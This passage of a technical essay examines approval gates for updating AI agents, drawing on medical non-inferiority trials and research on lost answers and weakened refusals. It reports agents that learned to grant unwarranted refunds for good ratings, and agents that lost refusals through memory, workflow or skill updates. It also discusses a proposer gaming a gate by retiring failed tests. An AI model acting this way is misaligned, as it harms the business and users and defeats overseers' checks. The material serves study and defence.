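Drug researchers call this kind of decline *bio-creep*. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by more than a small margin. *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes how a slightly worse treatment can pass and become the comparison for the next generation of trials. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, raises the same concern about stents and valves, where trials often allowed a relative margin above 1.5. If each generation is allowed to cause 1.5 times as many bad outcomes as the last, two generations can more than double them.

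Careless testing increases the danger. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of declaring non-inferiority can rise from the intended 2.5% to as much as 8–10%, because switching makes the two groups more alike. Grading errors have a similar effect in software tests. If the shop's grader marks 20% of replies wrongly at random, a true loss of 5 points looks like 3 on average. Such errors hide gains in a test for improvement, which tends to keep the incumbent in place, but in a retention test they hide losses and help bad updates pass.

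*A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original drug's trials against placebo. A software team can often rerun the original version on today's cases, which is better than relying on old records.

### Six approval policies compared

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated bio-creep in diagnostic software. The US Food and Drug Administration had just proposed letting manufacturers agree on a change procedure in advance and then release updates without further review, and the study compared rules that such a procedure might use.

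The simulated software decides whether a patient has a condition. Its sensitivity is the share of ill patients it detects, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. A modification counts as acceptable if it improves at least one of these scores and lowers neither by more than 5 points. The six policies are:

- *Blind* approves everything.
- *Fixed* keeps the first version forever.
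- *Reset* tests each candidate against the latest approved version.
- *Baseline* tests each candidate against the first version.
- *BAC*, short for bad approval count, tests each candidate against every version approved so far. It limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in a window of 15 rounds.
- *BABR*, short for bad approval and benchmark ratios, makes the same comparisons but can spend more of its error allowance after a version proves better than the previous benchmark.

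BAC and BABR compare a candidate with earlier versions, from oldest to newest, and stop at the first comparison it fails. A bad candidate can therefore be approved only if it passes the comparison with the first version relative to which it is unacceptable, so the policies need no correction for the number of versions compared.

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times. The first simulation was designed to provoke bio-creep. In each of 200 rounds, the developer proposed a version that was 2.5 points worse on one score and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which score got worse. Each proposal was acceptable compared with the current version, but approving two in a row lowered both scores by 1.25 points. Reset approved about nine updates on average, and both scores fell by about 7 points. Baseline, BAC and BABR approved about one update each, and their scores ended within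 about a point of where they started.

In the second simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then switched between worsening and improving every ten rounds. Baseline did badly, approving about 42 updates, including many that lost recent gains, because even the declining versions compared well with the weak first version. Reset kept most of the gains and had the highest average score.

The last column of the table comes from a simulation in which every proposal was 4 points better than the current version on both scores.

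| Policy | Steady decline, final sensitivity | Ups and downs, final sensitivity | Large improvements, average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | not reported | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

The last column also shows what protection cost. BAC and BABR averaged 1 to 2 points less than Reset because they took longer to approve good versions. They caught up in the end, and every policy that allowed updates finished at about 80%. (The paper's text gives a 4-point difference between the final models under BABR and Reset, but its table has both at 80.2%.)

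The delay did more harm when the developer retrained one model on a growing pool of data for 40 rounds. BAC approved about 2 updates and Blind approved 38. Average sensitivity was 82.5% under BAC and BABR, 84.0% under Reset and 92.2% under Blind. Approving everything worked well because retraining usually helped, but a manufacturer can't know that in advance.

BAC's guarantee assumes that patients and data sources stay the same. In another simulation, the proposals were worse on average but looked better at certain times. BAC approved some of them at those times and averaged 68.7% sensitivity, lower than the 71.2% from never updating. In the journal version, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) suggest tracking the scores of all earlier proposals to check that their ranking is stable before relying on such a policy.

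These simulations show that the best policy depends on what developers propose, and that comparing each candidate with every approved version worked reasonably well in all the stable settings. They can't show how often bio-creep happens in practice, because the proposals were invented and the software was far simpler than a language-model agent. A limit of 0.2 bad approvals in 15 rounds also allows about two in 150. Feng and colleagues conclude that automatic rules can't protect indefinitely without holding back too many improvements. They suggest a thorough review by human experts every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

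### Replacing the reference version

A fixed reference has the same weakness as Baseline. Suppose the shop's agent answered 70% of invoice questions when the shop froze its reference, and now answers 90%. With a 3-point margin, an update could lower that to 67% and still pass the retention test. The old version may also become impossible to run, for example if the provider withdraws its model. The shop will eventually want a newer reference, but if it can change references freely, small losses will start adding up again.

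Lonkar therefore requires a *bridge test* before any replacement of the reference. The old and proposed references run on the same fresh cases, and the proposed one passes only if the results establish with statistical confidence that it is worse by no more than a tolerance *ρ* fixed in advance. This makes it possible to limit the total loss since the beginning.

Write *Q*(*A*) for the true score of the current version on one protected ability. Call the original reference *R*0 and its successors *R*1, *R*2 and so on up to *R*K. The ordinary retention test ensures that *Q*(*A*) − *Q*(*R*K) is at least −*ε*. Bridge test number *k* ensures that *Q*(*R*k) − *Q*(*R*k−1) is at least −*ρ*k. The total change is the sum of these steps, because every score in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

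*Q*(*A*) − *Q*(*R*0) = [*Q*(*A*) − *Q*(*R*K)] + [*Q*(*R*K) − *Q*(*R*K−1)] + … + [*Q*(*R*1) − *Q*(*R*0)]

Replacing each bracket by its lowest permitted value gives

*Q*(*A*) − *Q*(*R*0) ≥ −(*ε* + *ρ*1 + *ρ*2 + … + *ρ*K)

The total permitted loss is therefore the current margin plus the sum of the bridge tolerances. With a margin of 0.03 and five bridges at 0.02, the total is 0.03 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.13. An agent that started at 90% could fall to 77% but no lower, however many updates the shop approved.

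Thirteen points may still be too many. The shop can set a total first and divide it up. With a total of 5 points and a 3-point margin, 2 points remain for all future bridges. Gains can also raise the guaranteed minimum. Suppose the old reference scored 70% and a bridge test shows that the new one is at least 15 points better. By the same cancellation, the guaranteed minimum is then 70 + 15 − 3 = 82%, up from 67% with the old reference. The shop should therefore move the reference after a large, well-tested improvement instead of waiting until the old version no longer runs.

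The changes measured at each step can be added together only if every test uses the same measure and the same mix of cases. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) derives a similar sum for gains when the mix changes, subtracting a penalty for the change at every step, including steps without an approved update. If five updates each guarantee a gain of 3 points, but the penalty is 1 point at each of 20 steps, the total penalty of 20 points exceeds the total gain of 15, so no net gain is guaranteed.

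Like the bounds on a single update, this one covers only tested behaviour. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the measured score and lowers the true one. At the shop, this could happen if each update made the agent better at the tested conversations but worse at untested ones. Comparing the agent with the original version on the same tests wouldn't reveal the decline. The shop can reduce this risk by adding new cases to the retention set whenever the agent learns something that customers come to rely on.

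### When the old behaviour ought to change

A retention test assumes that the old behaviour is worth keeping. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* similarly notes that a non-inferiority trial presupposes a well-established standard. The first version of a shop's chatbot may not be such a standard. Suppose it gave the delivery address to anyone who quoted an order number. Customers were satisfied, and the archive recorded the conversations as successes, some of which entered the retention set. An update that asks for identification first would fail those tests. The shop should move these cases to the safety set and reverse the expected answer.

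Behaviour that was once right can also become wrong. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, notes that fixed medical models can get worse as clinical practice and patients change. She proposes a system that weights a range of approval policies, from cautious to permissive, by how well they do on recent data. The software can also abstain from a prediction for a fixed penalty, much as the shop's agent might pass a customer to a member of staff. If conditions change only gradually, the average loss is at most that penalty plus a chosen margin. But the method needs correct answers for the cases it monitors, and it provides no way to determine what those answers should be after the shop changes its policy.

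Suppose the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, and 30 of its 300 retention tasks concern that period. A candidate that follows the new policy fails all 30 tasks, a 10% loss, so a gate with a 5% margin rejects it. The agent can't adopt the new policy until somebody changes the tests.

Rewriting the expected answers makes the reference version fail all 30 return tasks, because it still gives the old answer of 30 days. A candidate that also fails them then shows no loss, so the shop needs a separate minimum score on these tasks until it has a reference that answers correctly under the new policy. It can run the bridge test for that reference only on the other 270 tasks, because the old and new versions of the return tasks measure different things. The cumulative bound continues for the unchanged tasks and starts again for the rewritten ones. Lonkar recommends giving every change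 to a protected measure its own version number, which would keep the two periods separate in the records.

### Who may retire a test

Retiring failed tasks can be the easiest way to get a candidate through the retention check. If a candidate fails 16 of 300 retention tasks, its loss is 5.3%, which exceeds a 5% margin. Removing two of the failed tasks leaves 14 failures in 298, or 4.7%, and the candidate passes the raw check. Anyone who knows which tasks it failed can probably find two that look outdated, so the decision to retire a task must not rest with the modification path.

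Moser and colleagues give a more general reason to keep the proposer away from the gate. They prove that no automatic gate that always reaches a verdict can approve every real improvement and nothing else across all possible programs. The proof constructs a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate approves it and well if the gate rejects it. Ordinary updates contain nothing like this, so the theorem doesn't make testing useless. But the candidate is an extreme case of a practical problem. A proposer that can predict the gate can fit its updates to it, and being able to delete tests would make this much easier.

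Human developers can have the same conflict of interest. Feng and colleagues note that manufacturers have changed medical products without improving them, partly because competitors find it hard to compare their products with a benchmark that keeps changing. A company that can also rewrite its retention tests could hide a decline from its customers or fail to notice it.

Lonkar would separate three responsibilities: proposing changes, measuring them, and deciding which risks and trade-offs are acceptable. Retiring a test is part of the third. At the shop, the manager responsible for returns could decide that the 30-day answer is obsolete, and the support supervisor could then rewrite the tests. The agent can report that a test contradicts the current policy, and may well be the first to notice, but the test should stay in force until the manager decides.

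The manager should make that decision without knowing which candidates fail the test. She should record her reason, keep the old test, and run the incumbent on both versions of the retention set. If the incumbent's score rises from 88% to 94% on the day the tests change, the record will show that the agent did not improve.

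## Experiments on what updates break

The declines in the simulations by Feng and colleagues came from invented updates. Other researchers have changed one part of real models and agents and run the same tests before and after. Because everything else stayed the same, the change is the likely cause of any drop in score.

These experiments show that updates can cause losses, but not how often this happens in deployed products, because the researchers chose which updates to study, in some cases expecting problems. Most of the experiments used small or openly available models, and the researchers tested on fixed suites rather than on what customers ask.

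### How a better model loses old answers

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured lost answers in programs that classify images. Their *negative flip rate* is

NFR = (cases that the old version gets right and the new version gets wrong) / (all test cases)

Overall accuracy hides these flips because newly solved cases offset them. Suppose that in every 100 cases a new version solves 14 that the old one failed and fails 10 that the old one solved. Accuracy rises by 4 points, but users run into 10 new errors.

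Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, applied the measure to language models. They gave each model a small set of extra weights trained for the test in question, and retrained those weights whenever the underlying model changed. Results from both studies show how much a change in accuracy can conceal:

| Update | Test | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Negative flip rate | Old successes lost |
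|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | Classifying images | 69.8% | 74.2% | 4.9% | 7% |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 72.7% | 72.9% | 10.3% | 14% |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 24.5% | 33.1% | 8.5% | 35% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | HellaSwag | 69.8% | 78.0% | 3.1% | 4% |

The last column divides the negative flip rate by the old accuracy to give the share of previously correct answers that the new model gets wrong. Llama 2 was clearly better at school mathematics than Llama 1, yet it failed more than a third of the problems that Llama 1 had solved.

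How the shop builds its retention set determines which of the two rates it measures. The incumbent had solved all 300 of the shop's old tasks, so the 3% loss on them corresponds to the last column. If the shop had drawn old tasks at random, including ones the incumbent fails, new successes would have offset the losses. Measured that way, the switch to Llama 2 would have looked like a gain of 0.2 points on HellaSwag.

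However, a new model can have a high flip rate without being worse. Yan and colleagues trained the same ResNet-18 design twice on the same data. The two versions had almost identical accuracy, but 6.4% of the images were negative flips, or about 9% of the images the first version had classified correctly. A gate that allowed new failures on at most 5% of old successes would have rejected the second version, even though it was about as accurate as the first. When the shop changes its underlying model, it could reasonably allow more flips among ordinary tasks while keeping its separate minimum for reports of overheating chargers.

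### Training a model to keep its old answers

Developers can reduce flips by training the new model to imitate the old one, a technique called distillation. Plain distillation also copies the old model's mistakes, so Yan and colleagues gave extra weight to the cases the old model had got right. In the update from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, this cut the negative flip rate from 4.9% to 2.9%, while the new model's error rate rose from 25.9% to 26.5%.

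Yan and colleagues also tried having the new model imitate the old one only on the cases the old one had got right. With two versions of ResNet-18, this lowered the flip rate only from 6.4% to 5.3%. The rate fell to 2.4% when the new model imitated the old one on all cases and training gave extra weight to those the old one had got right. They concluded that a model has to learn the old behaviour from all the cases to reproduce it on the right ones.

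Averaging the outputs of 16 separately trained models reduced flips further, to 1.6% for the same ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 change, and also lowered the error rate. But running 16 models for every request is too expensive for most large products.

For each token (a word or piece of a word), the method in *MUSCLE* checks whether the model in training already predicts it correctly. If so, the method trains that model to imitate the new model, and if not, the old one. For the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this reduced the flip rate on HellaSwag from 10.3% to 6.1% and raised accuracy to 79.5%.

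Part of that reduction came from the higher accuracy, since a model that makes fewer mistakes tends to make fewer on questions the old model answered correctly. To separate the effects, Yan and colleagues divide the flip rate by the rate expected if the two models' mistakes were unrelated, which is the old accuracy times the new error rate. By this measure, flips on HellaSwag fell from 52% to 41% of the expected rate, a reduction of about a fifth, compared with two-fifths for the raw flip rate.

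The method helped most when the old and new models were about equally good. In the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, it slightly increased flips on HellaSwag. In the much larger step from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 in school mathematics, it lowered accuracy by 3 points and removed hardly any flips. Phi 1 had solved only 3.4% of those problems, so there were few correct answers to preserve. Echterhoff and colleagues also warn that imitation could pass on an old model's biases, but they did not test this.

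### Recent models and the search for a shortcut

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared five language model updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, using models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In every update, the new version failed at least 8% of the HumanEval programming problems that the old one had solved. The samples were small, at 43 to 125 solved problems per update.

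In one of Sheng and Lu's examples, a teacher gives five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, each with 15 students who pay $15 apiece. Qwen2.5 correctly calculated her weekly income as $7,425. Qwen3 answered $2,925, the total for a single weekday plus Saturday. Sheng and Lu had switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, which might have caught the error.

The experiments tested whether the model's confidence, or several measures of how far an update had shifted its outputs or internal state, could predict which answers the update would break. A reliable signal would let a developer send risky cases to a person, or back to the old model, without knowing the right answers. No signal was best for every update. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, changes in output probabilities more often added useful information.

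The old model's uncertainty didn't fully explain the flips either. The shop therefore can't save work by retesting only the questions its agent used to answer with low confidence, because the update will also break some answers the agent used to give confidently.

Researchers also disagree about whether the size of the shift in a model's output probabilities predicts how much it forgets in training. Sheng and Lu recount that Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found a strong and consistent link, while Chen and colleagues (2025), led by a different Chen from the one behind the safety survey, found a limited and inconsistent one. Both teams studied controlled fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. When two training runs bring the same gain, a developer might still prefer the one that changes the model less, but would still need a retention test.

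### When the grader changes

Updating the grader can distort every score that depends on it. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) asked successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama to rate how well passages answered search queries, on a scale from 0 to 3. They kept the instructions fixed and compared each rating with a human grade.

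Newer versions were not consistently better judges. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, exact agreement with the human grades on one set of queries fell from 55.8% to 35.6% under a simple prompt, but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% under a method in which the model scores a passage against a list of questions.

Some changes were even larger. Under the question-list method, agreement fell from 47.9% with Qwen2.5 to 15.2% with Qwen3, then rose to 56.4% with Qwen3.5. Repeated runs of the Gemini models differed by only about a tenth of a point, so random variation is unlikely to explain swings this large.

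Individual judgments also flipped where average agreement improved. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with the human graders more often than version 3.1 on both sets of queries, yet Yu and colleagues still report a regression rate of 5.7% under the simple prompt. Their results include commercial models, unlike most of the other experiments on lost answers. But they kept the prompt fixed, so the results only show what happens when someone swaps the model and changes nothing else. Rewriting the prompt for the new model might recover some of the loss.

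If the shop replaces the language model that grades its conversations, it should use the new grader on both the incumbent's answers and the candidate's. If it compares the candidate's new grades with the incumbent's old ones, the candidate could appear to lose 20 points only because the grader changed.

Updating an AI system's memories or skills can make it lose abilities, just as updating its weights can. But Lin and colleagues found that these losses were concentrated in a minority of the update sequences they tested.

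### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Most language models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, but later training can make them less likely to refuse. Pu and colleagues cite an early example by Qi and colleagues, first released in 2023, in which fine-tuning on harmless data reduced safety. A developer who finds nothing dangerous in an update's training examples therefore still needs to run the safety set.

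Narrow training can also change behaviour in unrelated areas. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025) in which models fine-tuned on insecure code went on to misbehave in other domains, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. A safety set that covered only programming would have missed most of the harm, which is a good reason to run the whole set after every update. However, Betley and colleagues deliberately chose insecure examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary training has the same effect.

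Shao and colleagues tested whether training can make a model less safe even when no unsafe examples are added. They used Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model invents programming tasks, solves them, and learns from whether the solutions work. Every model they tested was less safe after this training, as measured on several collections of harmful requests. They also repeated the training on two models, measured safety every 10 steps for 200 steps, and found that it declined gradually throughout.

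The material the models generated contained nothing explicitly harmful. Shao and colleagues suspect that the original safety training had only a shallow effect, which later learning easily wore away. The result may not fully apply to commercial products, because some of the starting models were base models, which had not been through the usual training to follow instructions.

A computer-use agent that trained on its own failures also became less safe. It carried out the kind of harmful instructions it had refused before training, and it no longer recognised phishing sites as a risk, though it had previously avoided them.

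Additional safety training only partly reversed the decline in safety after self-training. In one Absolute-Zero model, it raised the share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.8%, still below the original level.

### Weaker refusals with the same weights

An agent can also become less safe while its model stays exactly the same. Shao and colleagues tested this with 160 requests for malicious code. They made one update to an agent's memory and another to the workflow of a different agent:

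| Update | Refused before | Refused after | Harmful result before | Harmful result after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The memory belonged to a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder, a large open model. The agent worked through real software bugs for three rounds and saved strategies that had helped. With the strategies in its context, it refused 87 of the 160 malicious requests, down from 159. It produced a harmful result for 33 and neither refused nor produced a harmful result for the other 40.

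Successful harm rose by 20 points and refusals fell by 45, so a safety set that counts only successful harm would have missed the larger change. Both are worth recording because an agent that tries to comply with a harmful request and fails may succeed after the next update makes it more capable.

Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised refusals to 66.9% and lowered harmful results to 13.1%. This suggests that the agent had been following old strategies without checking whether they suited the new request. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) supports that explanation with cases in which a retrieved experience turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Some of these experiences involved harmless actions, such as lighting something in a household task, that became dangerous when the agent repeated them in a sensitive situation.

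The workflow update shows how an ordinary performance improvement can remove refusals. An automatic search tried 20 rounds of changes to a programming agent and kept the workflow that scored best on coding problems. That workflow made three separate attempts and chose among them, whereas the original produced a single answer. The selection step favoured detailed answers, so a harmful attempt could be chosen over a refusal or a harmless imitation.

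Making three attempts also gives the model more chances to comply. If each attempt refused independently 36.3% of the time, all three would refuse only 4.8% of the time, close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. Attempts by the same model on the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, so this can't be the whole explanation. But a designer could predict some loss of refusals from the workflow diagram alone.

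Adding a safety instruction to the selection step raised the refusal rate to only 13.1%. The rate of harmful results fell to 77.5%, still far above the original workflow's 54.4%.

### A refund agent that learned the wrong lesson

Another experiment by Shao and colleagues closely resembles the invented shop example. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave an agent a history of earlier actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In some histories, customers had given high ratings after refunds. The agent could please the next customer by offering an unnecessary refund, at the shop's expense.

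With these memories, leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted against the interests of users or the business in more than 60% of cases. None of the models did so without the memories. The researchers wrote the histories, so the figure measures how strongly a bad pattern in memory can influence an agent, but not how often agents develop such patterns on their own.

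In one experiment, a customer-service agent built up its own memory over 100 simulated conversations and was tested on ten requests after every ten conversations. Its behaviour stayed stable for 50 conversations and then suddenly got much worse. Between conversations 50 and 60, the agent granted a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

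The measurements are rough because they rely on ten test requests, and the sudden change comes from one simulated history. Even so, the contrast with Absolute-Zero's gradual decline is useful for planning tests. Monthly tests may catch slow decline from training in time, but a single new memory can change an agent's behaviour the same day.

Agents that build tools can store a weakness in the same way. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and invited the agent to write a reusable tool, and the second called for the tool in a setting where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. In some cases the tool was faulty, and in others the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. The experiment didn't test agents without a saved tool for comparison, so it can't show how much of the risk the update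 added.

### Useful skills with unsafe steps

The experiments by Shao and colleagues mostly measured safety alone. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured both usefulness and harm in agents that write skills from the tasks they complete, so its results can show whether the agents became more harmful as they became more useful.

They tested four agents, including Claude Code and Codex, with several methods of writing skills, for 21 combinations in all. Every agent ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. Each episode had 21 tasks in blocks of three:

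- three blocks of malicious tasks, alternating with three blocks of related harmless tasks, with the agent revising its skills after every block;
- a final block of three harmless tasks in a new session, with no further revision.

The researchers erased everything except the agent's saved skills between tasks. If the agent caused harm in a new session and an agent without saved skills did not, the harm must have come from the skills.

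Saved skills raised success on the harmless learning tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations and raised the rate at which agents completed malicious tasks in 17, so at least 11 combinations became both more useful and more harmful. A gate based only on useful work would probably have approved them.

The 17 rises vary widely in size. Each combination was tested on 225 malicious tasks, and one rise amounts to a single extra task and another to two. At the other extreme, a method called EvoSkill raised the rate from 43.6% to 83.6% on one agent. Part of any rise may come from the agent getting better at completing tasks of every kind, including malicious ones.

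Competence can't explain the harm in the new session, because every request there was harmless. All 21 combinations had saved at least one unsafe skill, 19 retrieved one in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. In 12 of those 15, the agent also completed more of the new tasks than it did without saved skills. The unsafe step was often part of a procedure that worked.

Language models judged the outcomes. A second judge found harm in 14 combinations instead of 15. On a sample of 450 task records, this second judge agreed with the majority of three human graders 93.6% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. The main result therefore probably doesn't depend on one unreliable judge.

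To find out where the harm came from, Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious blocks with harmless ones. The average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, while the agents completed about as many tasks as before. Most of the harm in this experiment therefore came from learning during malicious tasks, not from saving skills in itself.

In a separate test of two combinations, as few as three malicious tasks raised harm in the new session from 16.0% to 35.3%, and nine raised it to 41.3%. The starting rate of 16.0% is much higher than the 1.5% average in the other comparison, so the size of the effect varies with the agent and the set-up. Mixing harmless tasks into the same round of learning did little to reduce the harm.

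These rates would be poor estimates for a deployed product. Half of the tasks the agents learned from were malicious, a far higher share than most shops would receive. The researchers also built the episodes from three patterns that an automated attacker had already found to produce unsafe skills. The experiment is better evidence that a safety set should include ordinary requests, because testing an agent only with malicious ones would miss a skill that does harm when an ordinary customer asks for help.

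### Safety repairs that cost useful work

Mao and colleagues also tried to remove unsafe steps from the skills. Their method, SafeEvolve, uses one model to find dangerous passages in a new skill and another to delete or narrow them. It also makes the agent less likely to retrieve skills with a high risk score, and retires skills that keep leading to harm. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repaired skill only if it still works on a small set of harmless tasks.

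They compared these with unprotected learning and with a control that managed skills in the same way but looked only at usefulness. The results below average two skill-writing methods on one agent, with 150 new-session tasks in total:

| Method | Unsafe skill retrieved | Harm in new session | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
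| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve had the lowest rate of harm but also completed the fewest tasks. Adding the test on harmless tasks recovered most of the lost completions. The resulting difference in harm rates, 4.0% versus 5.3%, is only two tasks out of 150.

The control, which managed skills by usefulness alone, removed more than half of the harm and had the highest completion rate, perhaps because some unsafe skills also worked poorly. But it still retrieved an unsafe skill in almost a third of the tasks.

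## Experiments on whether approval tests pick the right updates

An update gate should catch losses like these, but a company using one can rarely tell how well it works. If the shop rejects a rule, it never learns what the rule would have done. Researchers can test a gate by running it on one set of cases and then scoring the candidates on cases it didn't use.

A gate can approve a harmful update or reject a useful one. Rejecting every update avoids all harmful approvals, so a gate that approves few harmful updates may be good at recognising useful ones, or it may just approve very few updates of any kind.

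### When there is nothing worth approving

ZayxShawn tested PACE, the gate that works like a bet, on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. In each round, another language model proposed one edit to the agent's prompt. The gate compared the old and new prompts on the same 40 problems every round. A separate set of 120 problems then showed whether each approved edit had raised accuracy.

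In one group of runs, the agent's answers varied randomly, as most deployed agents' answers do, and no large improvement was available. The table compares PACE with the usual rule of keeping any edit that raises the score. Results are averaged over three runs per model.

| Model size | Edits kept per run, usual rule | False approvals | Change in accuracy | Edits kept per run, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
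| 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 points | 0.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 points | 0.3 |
| 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

False approvals here include edits that made no difference, so the largest model could have 13 of them per run without getting worse. The smallest model scored 3.1 points lower, but that loss is uncertain because its results varied by about 7 points between runs. On a multiple-choice science test and a second set of arithmetic problems, the usual rule kept 12 to 16 edits per run, and 67% to 93% of them were false approvals.

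PACE avoided nearly all of this, but a gate that rejected every update would have too. These runs are good evidence against the usual rule, but they can't show whether PACE approves good updates, because there were hardly any.

### When there is one large gain to find

In other runs, ZayxShawn first added a harmful instruction to the prompt, so that deleting it would be a real improvement. PACE approved that deletion and no other edit in all five runs with each of the two larger models. Accuracy on the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose by 57 points, the same as under the usual rule. On the 3-billion-parameter model, it rose by 74 points with PACE and by 54 with the usual rule. The usual rule's results varied widely because it also kept a damaging edit in some runs.

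An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did as well as PACE, so the results support paired statistical testing in general more than betting. PACE did need about 18% fewer evaluations than the usual rule because it could stop early. It also kept the planted gain when ZayxShawn varied the strictness of the test tenfold and the number of problems from 20 to 80, but a method that tightens its standard over a long series of tests missed the gain completely at the strictest setting.

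Any reasonable test should detect a gain of 57 points, though, since it means about 23 more correct answers out of 40. With a milder handicap, only about 18 points could be gained. PACE gained 14 of them on average and made no false approvals. The usual rule gained all 18 and so reached higher final accuracy, but 17% of the edits it kept were harmful.

The improvement from the shop's replacement rule would be even harder to detect. On a typical sample of 40 complaints, the rule would win about five deciding cases and lose two or three, while the betting test needs at least eight wins. A gate that performs perfectly in the planted-gain experiment could therefore reject nearly every improvement of the size the shop is likely to see. The experiments also cover only prompt edits and one family of models.

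### Falling back on the original agent

*Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) compared several ways for an agent to learn from experience, using the same model for every method within each benchmark. The paper's own agent, RSEA, rewrites its general strategy, its list of skills and its playbook of procedures. After each rewrite, RSEA scores the new version on tasks that did not prompt the changes. If the new version does at least as well as the last, the next rewrite starts from it. But to be chosen as the final version, it must score strictly higher than all earlier ones, including the original agent with no added text. If no version does, RSEA keeps the original.

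The table shows success rates on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world) and τ-bench (customer service), and the average score from 0 to 1 on WebShop (online shopping).

| Method | Gate | ALFWorld | τ-bench | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | no updates | 64.6% | 41.7% | 0.429 |
| RSEA | strict improvement | 69.3% | 40.0% | 0.437 |
| ACE | keeps the best, ties allowed | 66.9% | 40.0% | 0.453 |
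| Agent Workflow Memory | none | 65.4% | 51.7% | 0.460 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | none | 70.7% | 36.7% | 0.136 |

Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites its notes as it works and has no gate, did best on ALFWorld but scored two-thirds lower than the original agent on WebShop. RSEA's gate rejected every rewrite for WebShop because each one made the agent worse, so RSEA kept the original agent. The small difference between 0.437 and 0.429 is therefore noise between two runs of the same agent.

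There is some reason to doubt Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that the gate matters more than what the agent writes. In their table, Agent Workflow Memory, which saves procedures from successful runs, did best on both τ-bench and WebShop, although it has no gate either. Dynamic Cheatsheet's collapse may have had as much to do with how it writes notes as with the missing gate. The samples are also small, with 60 tasks for τ-bench and 100 for WebShop.

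A fairer test is to remove the gate from RSEA itself, which the researchers did only on ALFWorld. Without separate tasks for selection, RSEA chose a version that solved 100% of the tasks it had learned from and 66.7% of the test tasks. The version chosen with the gate solved 67.3% of the test tasks, and the original agent solved 63.6%. The gate therefore improved the agent by only 0.6 points. Its main benefit here was a more accurate estimate of the agent's performance, because the 100% score was badly misleading.

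Even a strict approval test can accept updates that bring no real improvement if it reuses the same tasks. On τ-bench, the best score on the tasks used for selection rose from 20% to 36% over successive rewrites, but on 60 new tasks, the resulting agent solved 24 and the original solved 25.

RSEA's gate also checks only the overall average. On ALFWorld, the success rate for examining objects rose from 6.7% to 26.7%, while the rate for cleaning them fell from 80.0% to 73.5%. A gate with a separate minimum for each kind of task might have rejected that version or sent it back for repair.

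### Fixes that break something else

The gate in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* checks for this kind of side effect. When an agent's work goes badly, the agent writes a rule to prevent the failure from recurring. The gate then replays up to three recorded failures and up to two sessions with results worth protecting. It approves the rule if the relevant score rises by at least 5 points on one of the failures and no score falls by 5 points or more in any of the sessions.

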